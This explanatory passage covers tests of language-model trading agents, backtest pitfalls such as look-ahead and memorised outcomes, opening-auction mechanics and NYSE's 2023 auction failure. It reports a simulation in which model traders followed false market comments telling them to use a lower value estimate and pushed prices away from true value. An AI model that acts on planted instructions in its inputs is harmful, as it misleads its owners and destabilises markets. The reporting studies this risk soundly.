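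The test ran from 2 January to 31 July 2026 and covered 13,748 cases in which a company had potentially important news before the open. It included three commercial decision models (d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0) and Laya-Fin, an open model that the researchers had trained on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis code before unlocking the 2026 results, which they did only once, so they could not keep adjusting the method until it produced a profit.

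The analysis splits each day's return at the open:

1 + daily return = (1 + overnight return) × (1 + return after the open)

If a share closes at $100, opens the next day at $104 and closes at $103, its overnight return is 4% and its return after the open is about −0.96%. Multiplying 1.04 by 0.9904 gives 1.03, a daily return of 3%. Someone who buys at the open misses the 4% gain and takes the loss. The researchers also subtracted market and sector movements and divided the result by the share's typical daily move.

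They measured the quality of the forecasts with the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between the model's ranking of the shares and the ranking of their actual moves. A perfect ranking has an IC of 1, an unrelated one about 0 and a reversed one −1. When no two shares tie, the formula is:

IC = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of shares and *d* is the difference between a share's two ranks. In this invented example with five shares, rank 1 is the best:

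| Share | Model's rank | Overnight move (rank) | Move after the open (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +2.0% (2) | −0.4% (4) |
| B | 2 | +3.0% (1) | +0.5% (1) |
| C | 3 | +0.5% (3) | 0.0% (3) |
| D | 4 | −2.0% (5) | −0.6% (5) |
| E | 5 | −1.0% (4) | +0.3% (2) |

For the overnight move, the squared differences add up to 4, so the IC is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. For the move after the open, they add up to 20, so the IC is 0. In this example, the model's predictions closely match the overnight move but are useless to someone who buys at the open.

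The real results had the same pattern, with much lower numbers:

| Model | Average IC with the overnight move | Average IC with the move after the open |
|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Laya-Fin | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The commercial models' overnight results were statistically significant, but no model's results after the open were. An IC of 0.075 is small. Under standard statistical assumptions, a model with that IC ranks two randomly chosen shares correctly about 52 or 53 times in 100. The ranking was more informative at its extremes, where the fifth of shares that d1-ultra ranked highest each day beat the lowest fifth overnight by 0.81 typical daily moves.

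None of that overnight gain was available at the open. A strategy that used d1-ultra's ranking to buy some shares and bet against others, from the open to the close, would have lost money if each trade cost more than 0.1 basis points (0.001%). The researchers assumed a cost of 10 basis points (0.1%).

Even the overnight result overstates what the models could have earned. Part of the overnight move had already happened in pre-market trading when the models received the news at 9:15. In the earlier example, the share might have been trading at $103.50 by then. The test counts the whole rise from $100 to $104 as the model's gain, although a trader acting on its forecast could have earned only the last 50 cents. Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how much of the move came after 9:15.

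The overnight agreement also depended on when the news appeared. For d1-ultra, the IC was 0.115 when the latest article came out between 8 and 9:15 a.m., and 0.061 when it came out between 4 and 8 a.m. When there had been no news since 4 a.m., the IC was 0.024 and not statistically significant. The test therefore offers little support for using such models on news from the middle of the night.

Four of the six authors work for the private companies Zanista AI, TailState Intelligence and Increase Alpha. A company that sells trading tools would normally gain more from a positive result, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain this negative one. The private news data are a bigger concern, because they make the result hard to check even though the code is public. The sample also contains only large companies, and the share prices of smaller ones may adjust more slowly.

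### Judging whether a price has moved too far

A language model could still be useful at the open if it could tell a justified fall from an excessive one. Dehkordi and colleagues also tested this. After the close, they showed the models the day's news and the share's move, and asked whether the reaction was too small, about right or too large.

The models' answers did not predict later price moves. In 5,021 cases, d1-ultra judged that a share had reacted too little to the news. If those judgments had been right, the prices should have caught up, but 20 trading days later they had not. In an analysis added after the main test, the models' readings at 10 a.m., half an hour into trading, predicted price moves over the rest of the day no better than their readings before the open.

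Models are much better at explaining a move that has already happened. d1-ultra's interpretation of the day's news accounted for 0.82% of the variation in a share's own daily moves (those not due to the market or sector). When the model could also see the move and explain it, the figure rose to 15.8%. Yet the moves it could explain lasted no longer than the others. A supervisor who asks a model why a share is falling may therefore get a convincing answer whether or not the fall is justified.

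Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, asked agents whether share-price falls were larger than the news justified, using 409 falls of at least 3% that followed bad news about large US companies. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash assessed 385 of the falls with the company's name visible and judged 368 of them larger than the news justified. It bought after 96% of the 409 falls, so it earned about the same as a rule that bought after every one. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the falls to be in line with the news, but its purchases did not perform measurably better than the same rule.

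Within 20 trading days, 31.2% of the shares had closed at least 10% below the price at which the agent could have bought them, while 47.0% had regained at least half of the original loss. An agent that classifies nearly every fall as excessive cannot distinguish between these groups.

These tests cover ordinary reactions to news, in which many firms had time to trade. They do not measure whether a model could recognise a malfunction, such as the 30% fall in SK Hynix on a trade of one share. That may be easier, since the size of the trade and the absence of news are strong clues.

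### Trading at the next open or soon after a headline

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) had reported a more favourable result. According to Dehkordi and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT's reading of overnight headlines predicted the price move to the open and a smaller move in the same direction from the open to the close. Only an insider or a trader with early access to the news could have profited from the first move. Others could have traded on the second, but it became unprofitable once buying and selling together cost 20 basis points, or $20 on a $10,000 position.

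The two studies agree on the overnight move and differ on the smaller move after the open. One possible reason is that prices now adjust faster. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research in which the next-day profit from trading on language models' news scores had shrunk by early 2024. They found something similar in 27,556 news items from July 2024 to September 2026. A model's assessment had a correlation of 0.119 with the share's return on the day of the event and the day after, but only 0.023 when the return was measured from the first trade after the article appeared. The remaining correlation was too small to show that anyone could profit from it after costs.

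Wang's November 2026 benchmark tested complete agents. It replayed the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The agents saw only headlines published before each decision. They chose their trades after the close of every fifth trading day, and the simulator filled their orders at the next day's open and deducted trading costs.

Wang ran six models from four companies a total of 91 times and calculated each run's alpha, the part of its return that exposure to the market and common investing styles does not explain. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year.

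Removing the news made little difference to the agents' returns. In 18 comparisons, agents without headlines earned 0.3 percentage points less than agents with them, well within the margin of error. Agents given headlines about the wrong company earned 2.2 points less, also within the margin. Agents with the real headlines cited news as a reason for 29% of their decisions, but the headlines did not measurably raise their returns.

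The benchmark was a weak test of reacting to overnight news because its agent decided only once a week. It also did not include the largest models of 2026, and the wide margin of error for a single run could have hidden a modest advantage. Wang therefore also measured what a faster agent could have earned in the minutes and hours after a headline.

Ten heavily covered companies released earnings or guidance news outside the regular session 90 times in 2026. By the next day's close, the share had moved an average of 1.64 percentage points relative to the S&P 500 in the direction of the news, including 0.68 points in about the first hour. A trader who entered after that hour would have earned 0.85% after costs, and one who waited for the next regular open would have earned 0.71%.

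Those average profits are large, but they varied so much between cases that chance could explain them. Wang concludes that nothing measurable remained, but with only 90 cases, a real profit is still possible. Dehkordi's much larger sample makes one less likely at the open, at least for large companies. There is even less evidence on trading within minutes, since detailed prices were available for only 38 earnings and guidance events.

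*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents on live markets and found that their results worsened when they acted on older decisions. This suggests that the agents were responding to current information rather than guessing at random. It does not mean that they beat the market, because returns that fall with delay may have been ordinary without it.

### Why backtests mislead

Many trading agents look profitable in a backtest, a simulation on past data. A common error in backtests is look-ahead, which gives the simulated trader information that was not yet available. Suppose a company publishes good results at 4:05 p.m. and a database records only the date. The backtest pairs the headline with that day's 4 p.m. close and lets the agent buy at a price set five minutes before the news.

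Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that bought a share for one day after a headline reported better results than expected or a higher outlook, and bet against it after the opposite. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points per trade. With the exact publication times and trades at the next open, it lost an average of 6.7. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn 103.0 basis points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 with the correct times.

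Even software designed to catch this error can miss it. Wang's benchmark replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones, then checks whether anything the agent saw before that date changes. In the 2026 data, the chosen dates never fell on days when the agents made decisions, so the check missed every planted leak that lasted only a day. After Wang moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

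A language model may also have memorized the outcomes, because its training text can include articles about the price moves it must predict in the backtest. Removing later headlines from the data does not help, because the information is already in the model.

Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only company names and dates in 2022 and asked how the shares had moved over 20 trading days. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. Given only tickers and the dates of earnings announcements, it was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff (when its training data end) and 53.3% for those after it.

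A language model can appear skilled at trading because it remembers what happened. The Gemini-based agent earned 32.6 basis points per earnings announcement when it could see the company's name and the announcement came before its training cutoff. It lost 25.5 basis points per announcement after the cutoff. The effect varies with the task, however. In Wang's separate test of 20-day forecasts, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' names did not make its predictions more accurate.

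Hiding company names is only a partial remedy, because details such as a drug approval or a store count can still identify the company. Dehkordi and colleagues gave models 400 masked news descriptions, each with four possible companies from the same sector. Commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, while guessing from the amount of news about each company would have been right in 28%.

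The three commercial models could have remembered events from the test period. All three came out in October 2026, after that period, and the researchers could not rule out that the training data covered those months. They give several reasons to doubt that memory drove the overnight result. For example, restoring the names did not improve d1-ultra's overall forecasts. Memory would also tend to make the models look better, so it is a poor explanation for their failure after the open. The researchers plan another test using only news published from 22 October 2026.

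Anyone who tries many strategies will find some that succeed by luck. Dehkordi and colleagues examined 75 combinations of models and conditions for trading after the open. Eight did well enough in two earlier periods to pass a strict selection rule. In the 2026 test, five of the eight had effects in the wrong direction and the other three had only small effects. Laya-Fin had looked promising in late 2025, with an IC of 0.054 after the open, but its IC then fell to 0.010.

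Luck also affects individual agents. When Wang ran the same model over the same period and changed only a random setting, any two runs ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. A single impressive return is therefore weak evidence, especially if it ignores trading costs. Only 47 of the 80 complete trading systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed included explicit transaction costs.

### Whether similar models would trade alike

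An agent that earns no profit can still move prices, and many agents that make the same mistake can move them a long way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility by splitting each agent's trade into two parts. One part pushes the price towards the asset's true value. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, this part is a purchase in response to the $20 gap. The other part is everything else, such as reactions to recent trends, market stories or limits on the agent's portfolio.

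If these other reactions are independent, they largely cancel out across many traders. They do not cancel if the agents share them. For *N* agents, the variance of their average is:

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ *N* + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. The researchers measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a lower limit of about 0.010. The variance for 100 agents would be 0.00021 if they were independent, but with the measured correlation it would be about 0.0101, or 48 times as much.

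Those measurements came from seven language models that each responded to 64 invented market situations. The correlation was higher between models that scored well on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers might provide less protection than it seems. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the relationship with ability needs a larger test.

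The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The traders were copies of one language model, random traders, or a mixture of the two. A market maker quoted prices, and the price moved up when the traders bought more than they sold.

When the models had good information, replacing random traders with them brought prices closer to the asset's true value. Each model received a noisy estimate of that value and usually traded towards it. With only model traders, the average gap between price and value was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively on a mispricing left a smaller gap.

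In another version, the models also received eight market comments per round that did not all point in the same direction. The models still brought the price closer to the asset's value than random traders did, although prices became more volatile as the share of model traders rose.

False commentary reversed the result. All eight comments now said that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to use a lower one. With only model traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction just 42% of the time. Adding more model traders made the problem worse because they all received the same false comments.

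Adding more model traders helped only when they had a reasonably accurate estimate of value and no shared reason to distrust it. Real traders are not given such an estimate, and after overnight news they may disagree about what a company is worth. The false comments were also unusually forceful because they included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate. After a single false headline at 2 a.m., there would usually be some contradictory information and some sceptical traders.

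Wang's replays tested several models on real price histories. In the 2020 crash, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. All five models that traded regularly tended to buy shares with the most positive news. In the separate test of individual falls, by contrast, the GPT-based and Gemini-based agents usually bought. Similar models could therefore deepen one fall and cushion another, depending on what their owners ask them to do. The replays cannot measure the effect on prices, because simulated orders do not change historical prices.

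### Official warnings and missing evidence

The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned about correlated AI trading before these experiments. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions, react the same way under stress, and so amplify a shock.

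In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF gave more weight to the benefits. It argued that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but faster and more volatile under stress. It advised authorities and trading venues to consider whether to change automatic halts and their other mechanisms for handling sudden price moves.

The simulation by Ross and colleagues is consistent with both warnings, but it does not show how likely such an event is. None of the experiments described here identifies language-model orders in a real market. An exchange cannot tell from an order whether a language model chose it, which model did, or what news the model received, so nobody can tell from public data how much overnight or opening volume comes from these agents.

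To find a harmful effect of shared models, researchers would need to compare how firms that use the same model and firms that do not trade after the same news. They would also need to check whether any extra selling later proved mistaken, because traders can make similar trades for good reason, as they did after ASML's results. An outage at a large model provider could offer another test, since its clients' agents would stop trading for a reason unrelated to the market.

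## How the opening auction turns waiting orders into one price

The exchange collects orders before the open, finds the price at which the most shares can trade, and executes all the auction's trades together at that price. A firm therefore gains little in the auction from being a millisecond faster than its rivals, and a language model that needs four minutes to make a decision can still submit its order in time. The morning's first limits on how far a share's price may move are usually set from the auction price.

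### The clearing algorithm

In continuous trading, an exchange compares each new order with a list of waiting orders, called the limit order book. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) explain in *Limit order books* that a new order that fits a waiting one trades immediately at the waiting order's price. If the new order is larger, the rest of it moves on to the next-best price.

Before an opening auction, the exchange lets buy and sell orders overlap without matching them. At the open, its program takes these steps:

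1. For each possible price *p*, it adds up the shares that buyers would take. This total, D(*p*), includes every buy order with a limit of *p* or higher.
2. It adds up the shares that sellers would deliver. This total, S(*p*), includes every sell order with a limit of *p* or lower.
3. It takes the smaller total, because every trade needs a buyer and a seller: V(*p*) = min(D(*p*), S(*p*)).
4. It chooses the price with the largest V(*p*).
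5. If several prices tie, it applies further rules.

Suppose a share closed at 100 and bad news broke overnight. Buyers want 300 shares at up to 97, 400 at up to 95 and 500 at up to 93. Sellers offer 600 shares at any price, 200 at 93 or more, 300 at 95 or more and 200 at 97 or more. Just before the open, someone sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to 95.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade | Shares wanted with the late order | Shares that can trade with the late order |
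|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 300 | 1,300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 95 | 700 | 1,100 | 700 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| 93 | 1,200 | 800 | **800** | 1,500 | 800 |

Without the late order, the auction clears 800 shares at 93. At a lower price, only the 600 shares whose sellers accept any price would be for sale, and at a higher price there would be fewer buyers. The late order for 300 shares moves the result to 1,000 shares at 95, raising the opening price by more than 2%. Everyone who bid 93 now buys nothing.

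If the same sell orders had arrived one after another in continuous trading, earlier sellers would have received better prices. The first seller, with 600 shares, would have sold 300 at 97 and 300 at 95, for an average of 96. The next, with 200 shares, would have received an average of 94. In the auction without the late order, both receive 93. That is worse for sellers and better for buyers than continuous trading would have been, but sellers no longer get a better price by arriving first.

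Arrival time can still decide who trades. At 93, the buyers with higher limits take 700 of the 800 shares, which leaves 100 for the buyers who bid exactly 93 and together want 500. Euronext, Nasdaq and many other exchanges fill the earliest such orders first. Nasdaq restated its rules on execution priority in July 2023, partly to correct errors and omissions, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023).

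Prices tie when the same number of shares would trade at each. If buyers want 500 shares at up to 96 and sellers offer 500 at 94 or more, every price from 94 to 96 trades 500 shares. Exchanges then use a reference price to choose among them. A rule that chose the price nearest to the previous close of 100 would open the share at 96. A rule that used the midpoint of the current quotes, say 94.50, would open it at that midpoint. After overnight news, the first rule pulls the opening price towards a previous close that the news has made out of date.

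Cboe's BZX exchange uses current quotes to calculate the price it publishes before its auctions. It chooses the price at which the most shares would trade. If several prices tie, it chooses the one that leaves the smallest surplus of buyers or sellers, and then the one closest to the midpoint of the best US bid and offer. If no valid midpoint exists, it uses the price of an earlier trade in its place.

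An auction with only one buyer and one seller can produce a price as strange as those in the one-share trades in SK Hynix, whichever version of the algorithm it uses. Collecting orders for longer makes this less likely, and Euronext delays the opening of a share that has too few orders.

### Indicative prices and imbalances

Before the open, exchanges repeatedly calculate and publish an indicative price, which is the price at which the auction would clear if it ended at that moment. NYSE American, a smaller sister exchange of NYSE, defines it in a rule filing in the Federal Register (2026) as the best price at which the maximum volume can trade. The calculation includes shares that traders have hidden from public view, so nobody outside the exchange can reproduce it exactly.

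An imbalance is the surplus of buy or sell orders at a given price. In the example, buyers at 93 want 400 more shares than sellers offer. A market maker that sees this surplus could sell 400 shares at 93, which would raise the volume to 1,200 shares and leave the price unchanged. If the late order arrives first, the indicative price rises to 95 and the message changes to show a surplus of 100 shares for sale. A program that reacts to these messages has to allow for a single order reversing the imbalance.

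A trader can also create a false impression of demand by sending a large order and cancelling it just before the auction. If the late buyer in the example did this, the price would fall back to 93, and anyone who had bid more because of the higher indicative price would have been misled. Euronext Paris lets traders cancel orders until the auction, but since August 2015 it has held the auction at a random moment in the 30 seconds after 9 a.m., so a trader cannot time a last-second cancellation precisely. Nasdaq forbids cancellations in the final minutes before the auction.

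### Nasdaq's automated cross

Nasdaq calls its opening auction the opening cross. Traders can send a market-on-open order, which accepts any auction price, or a limit-on-open order, which sets the worst acceptable price. They can also send an imbalance-only order, which trades only against other auction orders and helps to absorb a surplus. The SEC approved the present timetable in April 2021, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2021):

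- From 4 a.m., traders can enter, change and cancel auction orders.
- At 9:25 a.m., changes and cancellations stop. Nasdaq starts to publish the size and direction of the imbalance every 10 seconds, but withholds indicative prices because they could swing widely at this stage.
- At 9:28 a.m., Nasdaq stops accepting market-on-open orders. It now publishes the imbalance every second, together with indicative prices. It still accepts limit-on-open orders, but restricts their prices.
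- At 9:29:30 a.m., it begins to treat most new limit-on-open orders as imbalance-only orders. It accepts imbalance-only orders until the cross at 9:30 a.m.

Nasdaq restricts the prices of late orders using two reference prices, the previous day's official close and a price it calculates from the orders at 9:28. A late buyer may bid no more than the higher of the two, and a late seller may ask no less than the lower. If an order's price is outside these limits, Nasdaq changes the price instead of rejecting the order, unless the sender chooses otherwise.

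In an example from Nasdaq's guide, a share closed at $10.00. At 9:28, buyers want 200,000 more shares than sellers offer, the reference price is $10.30 and the indicative price is $10.40. Late buyers can bid up to $10.30, while late sellers can ask as little as $10.00. New buy orders can therefore add little to the 200,000-share gap, but new sell orders can close it.

The restriction is less helpful when important news breaks at 9:29. If the news adds a dollar to the value of this share, a buyer may now be willing to pay $11.30, but the restriction lowers the order's limit to $10.30, which may be too low to trade in the auction. Sellers who sent their orders before the news cannot withdraw them. Part of the reaction may have to wait until continuous trading begins, when the price can jump moments after an opening that looked orderly.

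The ban on cancellation also applies to orders that a malfunctioning program sends by mistake. If a firm discovers at 9:26 that its program has mistakenly ordered 50,000 shares, it cannot withdraw the order from the cross, as it could have before 9:25. Until 9:28 it can send a market-on-open order to sell the same number. If both orders execute in full, they do so at the same price, so the firm loses little beyond fees. After 9:28 the price restriction means that an offsetting order may not execute.

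Nasdaq also limits an auction's clearing price with a collar, which keeps it within a set distance of a reference price. In a 2025 filing with the SEC, Nasdaq listed its opening auction among those with price protection. Before a change described by the SEC (2021), the collar for its closing auction was the greater of 50 cents or 10% of the midpoint between the best bid and offer.

A collar limits the opening price whether a large move comes from a malfunction or a correct reaction to news. It keeps a mistaken order from trading at an absurd price, but after a failed drug trial it can also hold the opening price above what any informed buyer would pay.

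### A person who can delay the open

On the New York Stock Exchange, a designated market maker (DMM), a trading firm with staff on the exchange floor, is responsible for opening each listed share. It can do this with an algorithm or by hand. It must open each share as close to 9:30 as possible without undue haste, particularly when the price has moved a long way.

According to an NYSE fact sheet (2021), the DMM's algorithm can open a share if the auction price is within 10% of the reference price, but a person must handle a larger move. In the earlier example, an open at 93 after a close of 100 is a fall of 7%, so the algorithm could open the share. An open at 75 would be a fall of 25% and would need a person.

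| | Nasdaq | New York Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the auction | Exchange's program | DMM, by algorithm or by hand |
| First auction orders | 4 a.m. | 6:30 a.m. |
| Imbalance messages | From 9:25 a.m., with indicative prices from 9:28 | From 8 a.m., every second if something has changed |
| Last chance to cancel an order | Just before 9:25 a.m. | Until the share opens, even after 9:30 a.m. |
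| Time of the auction | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. or later |
| Treatment of a very large move | Automatic price protection | Manual opening if the move exceeds 10% |

Before a large move, the DMM may publish a pre-opening indication, a price range in which it expects the share to open. This invites more orders and gives anyone who thinks the range is wrong time to respond. The DMM should also consult a Trading Official, who impartially assesses unusual situations. A person who suspects that a single faulty program is behind the imbalance can therefore wait and ask questions. The firm responsible can also use the delay to withdraw its orders, because NYSE lets traders cancel until the share opens.

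These powers have limits. A DMM must include all orders eligible to trade at the auction price, even those it considers foolish. The share can trade on other exchanges while NYSE waits. A delay also doesn't reveal what a company is worth. The rules ensure that a person looks at a large move, but not that the person judges it correctly.

Most openings do not need this kind of judgement. When NYSE temporarily closed its trading floor in March 2020, DMMs could work only electronically. NYSE (2020) reported on 26 March that they had still handled well over 90% of that week's opening and closing auctions, with the exchange's own system running the rest.

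Auctions run by the exchange have collars, which limit how far the auction price can be from a reference price. The limit is usually 15 cents or 10% of the reference price, whichever is greater, according to guidance NYSE (2020) issued for the floor closure. Auctions run by the DMM have no such collar, so a person can open a share 25% lower when the news justifies it.

Both the 10% test and the collars depend on the reference price. NYSE had long used the previous close for the DMM's 10% test. In February 2026 it filed a new method, which it expected to introduce by the third quarter (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2026). The new reference is the price of that day's latest trade, if it was for at least one round lot, the standard trading unit (100 shares for most stocks). Without such a trade, NYSE uses the midpoint of current quotes or,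 failing that, the previous close or its own latest calculation.

Suppose the share that closed at 100 and should open at 75 has traded at 76 in the pre-market. The old method compares the opening price with the previous close, and because the difference is 25%, a person has to handle the open. The new method compares it with the pre-market price, and because the difference is only about 1%, the DMM's algorithm can open the share. People will then spend less time on moves already reflected in pre-market prices.

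The change also makes the test depend on pre-market trading, which is thin for most shares. If the last trade before the open was a mistake at 76 and the share was still worth 100, a normal opening would look like a jump of more than 30% and would have to be handled manually. That would take time but do little harm. It would be worse if a false headline drove both the pre-market price and the auction orders down to 76. The opening would then pass the test, although the old method would have required a manual opening.

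NYSE's minimum size would exclude tiny trades like those in SK Hynix. The new method also leaves out pre-market trades reported from outside the exchanges. Neither safeguard would exclude a larger trade at a bad price.

### Fast traders before the open

An auction reduces the value of speed, which gives high-frequency traders less reason to take part before continuous trading starts. In *Low-Latency Trading and Price Discovery*, Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues studied 1,702 shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange using data from 2013, and identified traders by the servers that sent their orders. Only about a quarter of the high-frequency traders active during the day also took part before the open.

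That minority sent many orders, which tended to move the indicative price towards the eventual opening price and reduced imbalances in the auction. During continuous trading, high-frequency traders as a whole tended instead to use up other traders' waiting orders. The researchers found no sign that fast traders damaged the opening when prices were unusually volatile, which is some evidence against the fear that they make such openings worse.

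On Euronext's Paris exchange, high-frequency traders were among the main participants before the open. The exchange accepted orders from 7:15 a.m. and held its auction at 9 a.m. In the 2017 working paper *Coming Early to the Party*, Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues found that most high-frequency traders became active only after 8:30. By then, companies had usually published their results and the large brokers had held their morning calls. High-frequency traders could also learn by sending an order, watching how the indicative price responded, and cancelling the order at no cost.

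High-frequency traders led the adjustment of the indicative price in Paris, but their speed gave them no clear advantage. The researchers calculated what each order would have earned if its owner had closed the position one minute after the auction. High-frequency traders made money on orders from the last minute and lost money on earlier ones. Slower firms that traded for themselves had a similar pattern of profits in the final second.

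Bellia and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some slower firms may have known more about the companies, which compensated for their lack of speed. And because everyone knew the auction would take place at exactly 9:00, even a slow trader could check the indicative price a few seconds earlier and still send an order in time. Speed would have mattered more if important news had arrived in the last instant, which is rare. The calculation also leaves out the race to close the position afterwards, when fast firms have the advantage again.

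Many of the fast traders' orders were so far from the opening price that only an extreme price move could reach them. The researchers call them "flash crash" orders, after the sudden US market fall of 6 May 2010, and believe the traders wanted to be first in the queue if such a fall occurred. In a crash, these bids would let desperate sellers trade, but at very low prices.

Boussetta, Lescourret and Moinas (2018) studied the same exchange from May 2012 to December 2013 in *The Role of Pre-Opening Mechanisms in Fragmented Markets*. They found that slow brokers, who acted for clients, sent many of their orders between 7:15 and 7:45, and that more than half of these orders traded at least in part that day. Fast firms that traded for themselves joined in the last half-hour before the open, while dedicated market makers hardly took part.

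*Click First or Last?* (Daures, Moinas and Boussetta, 2026), a later study of the same period, gives figures for 97 French shares. Its "skilled proprietary traders" are firms that trade profitably for themselves, most of which use fast systems.

| Type of trader | Average orders per share, 7:15–7:45 a.m. | Average orders per share, 8:30–9 a.m. | Pre-opening orders that traded during the day |
|---|---|---|---|
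| Skilled proprietary traders | 0.2 | 265 | 8.4% |
| Slow brokers acting for clients | 52 | 23 | 44.4% |
| Other traders, mostly acting for clients | 0 | 48 | 15.1% |

Slow brokers had good reason to send orders early, because an early order gets a better place in the queue and shows that a client wants to trade, which can attract someone to take the other side. They sent more early orders on days when a good place in the queue was worth more, such as after an increase in the minimum gap between prices. A trader with private information prefers to hide it until competitors have no time to respond. Consistent with this, the skilled traders sent more late orders on days when companies had reported results overnight.

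The slow brokers' early orders still carried information. When buy orders outnumbered sell orders in the first minutes, the share tended to end the day higher, and the same was true of the skilled traders' late orders. These correlations don't show how much the orders themselves moved the price.

Opening prices were informative, but Boussetta and her colleagues found that part of the move from the previous close to the indicative price tended to reverse in the 15 minutes after the open. They attribute the reversal to temporary pressure from buyers or sellers who had found too few traders to take the other side. This is plausible because the auction handled only 1.3% of the day's volume in large companies' shares and 1.9% in small companies' shares, compared with about 10% in the 1990s.

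On 6 June 2013, a technical fault stopped Euronext from accepting orders at the usual time, which let Daures and her colleagues test what the pre-opening period contributes. Order entry began at 9:21 and the auction took place at 10:00. Chi-X, a rival venue with no opening auction, started continuous trading at 9:00. The skilled traders moved to Chi-X, but prices there were less accurate than usual until Euronext opened.

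The researchers compared that day with cases in which Euronext had collected orders normally but delayed the auction because there were too few. In those cases, prices on Chi-X were not significantly less accurate. Publishing orders and indicative prices before the open therefore seems to have mattered more than the auction trades. The comparison is rough because it sets a single day against delayed auctions in thinly traded shares.

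All these data are more than a decade old and predate language-model agents, so they cannot show what proportion of today's auction orders comes from fast firms. Paris has since randomized the time of the auction, which removes one reason slow traders could keep up in the final second. The rules also differ between exchanges. Traders in Paris could test the market with orders and cancel them until the auction, whereas on Nasdaq an order entered at 9:26 is binding. The incentives to submit orders early for a place in the queue and late to hide information are more likely to have lasted than the exact times and percentages.

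### The NYSE failure of 24 January 2023

On 24 January 2023, NYSE began continuous trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without holding an opening auction. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the failure to the evening before, when NYSE staff switched on a backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they mistakenly sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running.

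An automatic check of the backup failed at about 11 p.m. The staff knew that unfinished hardware work was one reason and marked the check as resolved without looking for others. During the night, both systems connected to the industry's shared data feed. For the 2,824 securities, the backup connected first and sent quotes with a price and quantity of zero.

The data feed returned these quotes to the main system, which treated any NYSE quote from that day as proof that the auction had taken place. At 1:48 a.m., the staff noticed that both systems were running. They shut down the backup and restarted the main system, which cleared its memory, but another NYSE program had stored the false information and sent it again. By about 3:33 a.m., the staff believed they had solved the problem.

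At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions. It cancelled orders marked for the auction only and matched the rest. This was dangerous because sellers could get a much worse price. Suppose all the buyers in the earlier example had sent auction-only orders, and the only other bid was a forgotten one for 600 shares at 80. That bid would not have changed the auction price of 93, but with the auction skipped, the order to sell 600 shares at any price trades against it at 80.

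Every program in such a trade may be working as its owner intended. The seller set its program to accept any price because it expected an auction with many buyers. The failure was at the exchange, and cutting off the trading firms would not have corrected it.

NYSE's first trades also set the initial price bands that limit how far a share can move. No bands limited those first trades, and more trades followed before the new bands arrived, according to an NYSE statement reproduced in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). In 84 securities, the first price was so far from prices elsewhere that it triggered automatic pauses almost immediately. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. Walmart, McDonald's and Wells Fargo were among the companies affected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE glitch caused by manual error in disaster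 recovery program*.

The pauses stopped trading in the worst-affected shares and led to proper auctions, which the DMMs carried out. They did not tell NYSE's staff what had gone wrong:

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | Continuous trading begins without auctions in 2,824 securities |
| 9:47 a.m. | Staff conclude that all systems have worked normally |
| 9:48 a.m. | NYSE publishes a notice that its status is normal |
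| 9:50 a.m. | NYSE tells the SEC that a client's quotes caused the pauses |
| About 10:09 a.m. | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place |
| 10:21 a.m. | NYSE tells its members about the problem |
| 10:53 a.m. | Staff are still trying to count the affected securities |

The staff had confirmed that the quotes in the 84 securities justified the pauses, but nobody had asked why the first prices were so strange. NYSE's monitoring showed whether a share was open, but not whether an auction had opened it. NYSE therefore took about 39 minutes to discover that it had skipped auctions, and in its 9:50 call with the SEC it attributed the pauses to a client's quotes.

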